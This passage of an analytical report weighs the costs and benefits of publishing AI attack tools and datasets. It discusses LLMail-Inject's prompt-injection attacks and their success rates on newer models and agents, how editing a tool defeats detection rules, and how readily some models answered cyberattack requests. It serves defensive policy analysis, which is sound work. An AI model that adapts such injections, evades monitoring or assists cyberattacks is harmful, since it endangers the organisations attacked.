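Publication reduces successful attacks only once about 89% of the targets have applied the fix. Until then it increases them, and those extra attacks count against any later benefit. If the tool had increased the number of attackers by only a tenth, because most of them already had the algorithms, the same fix would need to reach only about 12% of targets. The dispute over whether the attacks were "already public" is about how much the tool increased the number of attackers.

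Even software patches take time to spread. The weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers exploit were old ones that organisations should already have fixed. Patching quickly can also cause problems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, and that by November US policymakers were dealing with outages that Johnson says appear partly due to widespread patching. Martin also describes a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A tool that lets AI agents attack may therefore help attackers before the corresponding defensive tools help their targets.

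Weaknesses in machine learning systems range from very easy to nearly impossible to fix. The attacks in MLOKit exploit broad permissions and missing logs. A company can restrict the permissions and switch on the logs in an afternoon, though the logs take up storage, so publishing the tool probably helps defenders who read the instructions more than it helps attackers. Evasion attacks on image classifiers are much harder to stop. Adversarial training lowered the classifier's accuracy by ten percentage points in Eykholt and colleagues' tests, and many companies would not accept that loss.

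Prompt injection falls somewhere between the two. No patch removes the underlying weakness, but a company can take away an email assistant's permission to send messages, or separate the part that reads messages from the part that sends them. Someone who publishes an attack could describe such measures alongside it, because defenders can adopt them without waiting for a better model.

The framework also leaves a gap around monitoring, because Shevlane and Dafoe focused mainly on whether defenders could prevent misuse. A company that cannot fix a weakness can still watch for attempts to exploit it, and a published tool lets it check whether its alerts work. For weaknesses without a patch, this may be the main benefit of publication. Companies get this benefit only if they run the tool against their monitoring, and none of the sources on Counterfit, Arsenal or MLOKit reports how many have.

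### Publishing attack data

The LLMail-Inject organisers released the contest platform, the code, details of the defences and all the attacks, with labels showing how far each attack got. Other organisers were more cautious. According to *LLMail-Inject*, Zou and colleagues did not release the dataset from their contest on indirect prompt injection, and Bazinska and colleagues released only a subset that they described as lower quality. The organisers of the later contest with 464 participants published 95 of its successful attacks.

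The full release of the LLMail-Inject attacks has helped research on defence. Hashmi and colleagues, Fomin, the CourtGuard team, and Cheng and Tsao all used the attacks, and their results corrected or qualified some of the organisers' findings. For instance, researchers outside the contest needed the full records to show how badly a detector trained on the first phase did on the second.

The data could help attackers too. When the organisers replayed attacks on newer models, 58% succeeded on GPT-4o and 32% on the specially trained SecAlign. The attacks also succeeded 37% of the time on a simple coding agent and 28% to 45% of the time on file-management tasks.

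The organisers had a language model sort the second phase's successful attacks into 12 families of techniques, then used this list to generate 500 new attacks. Ninety of these (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. A 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send many emails. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 64% chance of at least one success, although a monitor would also have 50 chances to detect the attack.

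It is less clear how much the release adds to an attacker's abilities. Google's researchers developed highly successful injections against an undefended model for less than $10 each, so a determined attacker doesn't need the dataset. Someone without the skill to do this could copy an email from the dataset, but would still have to adapt it to the target's tools and get it past the target's filters. Defenders can also blocklist the published attacks, as the organisers did in the second phase. On balance the full release looks justified, but these attacks were already cheap to develop, and the same judgement would not automatically apply to a collection of new attacks on the latest models.

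Publishing a dataset causes another problem, because developers can then train detectors on it, and it stops being a fair test. For example, PIGuard had a 95% detection rate on BIPIA, whose documents were in its training data. An organiser could deal with both problems by publishing most of the attacks and keeping a random sample secret to score outside teams' detectors, as TrojAI did with its test models. The organiser would have to pay to run that service, and the sample would become less useful as attackers developed new methods.

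### Releasing detection rules or restricting access

IBM published its attack tool, MLOKit, together with advice on detecting it. Hawkins and Thompson wrote that they meant the tool to raise awareness and make such attacks easier to detect. They also designed it so that other people could add platforms and functions, which makes it more useful to testers but means that later attacks may not match any detection rule.

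Releasing a tool and its detection rules at the same time still gives attackers a head start. MLOKit works as soon as someone downloads it, whereas several of IBM's rules detect nothing until the customer turns on extra logging. A publisher could shorten this head start by releasing the rules and the logging advice a few months before the tool. The rules would reveal part of the method, but a skilled attacker could probably have worked that out already, and unskilled attackers would have to wait for the tool.

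Without such planning, detection rules can be years late. Google released 165 detection signatures for Cobalt Strike in November 2022, about ten years after the product went on sale. Google targeted older versions, which criminals typically used, to avoid flagging licensed testers running the current one. Defenders cannot use the version to tell criminals from testers when a tool is open source, because both can download the same version on the same day.

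Rules that look for a particular tool also go out of date easily. The FBI notes that ARTEX traffic and files may contain the word "artex", and one of IBM's searches looks for "mlokit". Litvak's proposal to build unusual values into attack tools would produce more clues of this kind. Rules based on these clues catch careless attackers with almost no false alarms, but anyone who can edit the tool's code can remove the clues. The FBI also describes behaviour that is harder to disguise, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the immediate use of newly found passwords. A team that tests its monitoring with a published tool should change the tool's name and default settings for some of the attacks, to check that its rules do not depend on them.

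The most restrictive options are to keep a tool private or to give it to defenders first. OpenAI uses its automated attacker GPT-Red only in-house, which keeps it from criminals but also from every other company that might want to test its own agents. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

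Access to a hosted model is easier to control than access to a program like Cobalt Strike. Customers send requests to Anthropic's computers and never receive a copy of the model, so they can't crack it and pass it on. Anthropic can also close an account or search its records for misuse. Criminals can still steal or resell access, as the NCSC describes, but the provider has a chance of detecting them.

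Such a restriction gives defenders time, and how much depends on how quickly other developers catch up. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the trend continued, other developers' models could match it by about the end of the year. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected defenders therefore had exclusive access to a model of this class for about two months, and perhaps a few more months before models without such safeguards caught up.

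Attackers can work without access to the best models. The FBI found that those using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper models, partly because these showed no sign of refusing when the user described the work as penetration testing. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 44% of them, compared with less than 16% for every closed model from a leading developer and less than 1% for the best two. A language model judged whether the answers were specific enough to act on, but nobody tested whether they would work. Still, the gap suggests that many attackers will respond to restrictions on the best models by switching to permissive ones.

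The organisations that receive a head start also benefit most from it. Anthropic's programme could protect many others indirectly if the selected organisations fixed widely used software and everyone installed the updates. But ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built for a single department. The owners of these systems are unlikely to be among the first to get a restricted tool, and no central software maker will send them a patch. A free tool with clear instructions and working detection rules may be more useful to them than a better but restricted one.
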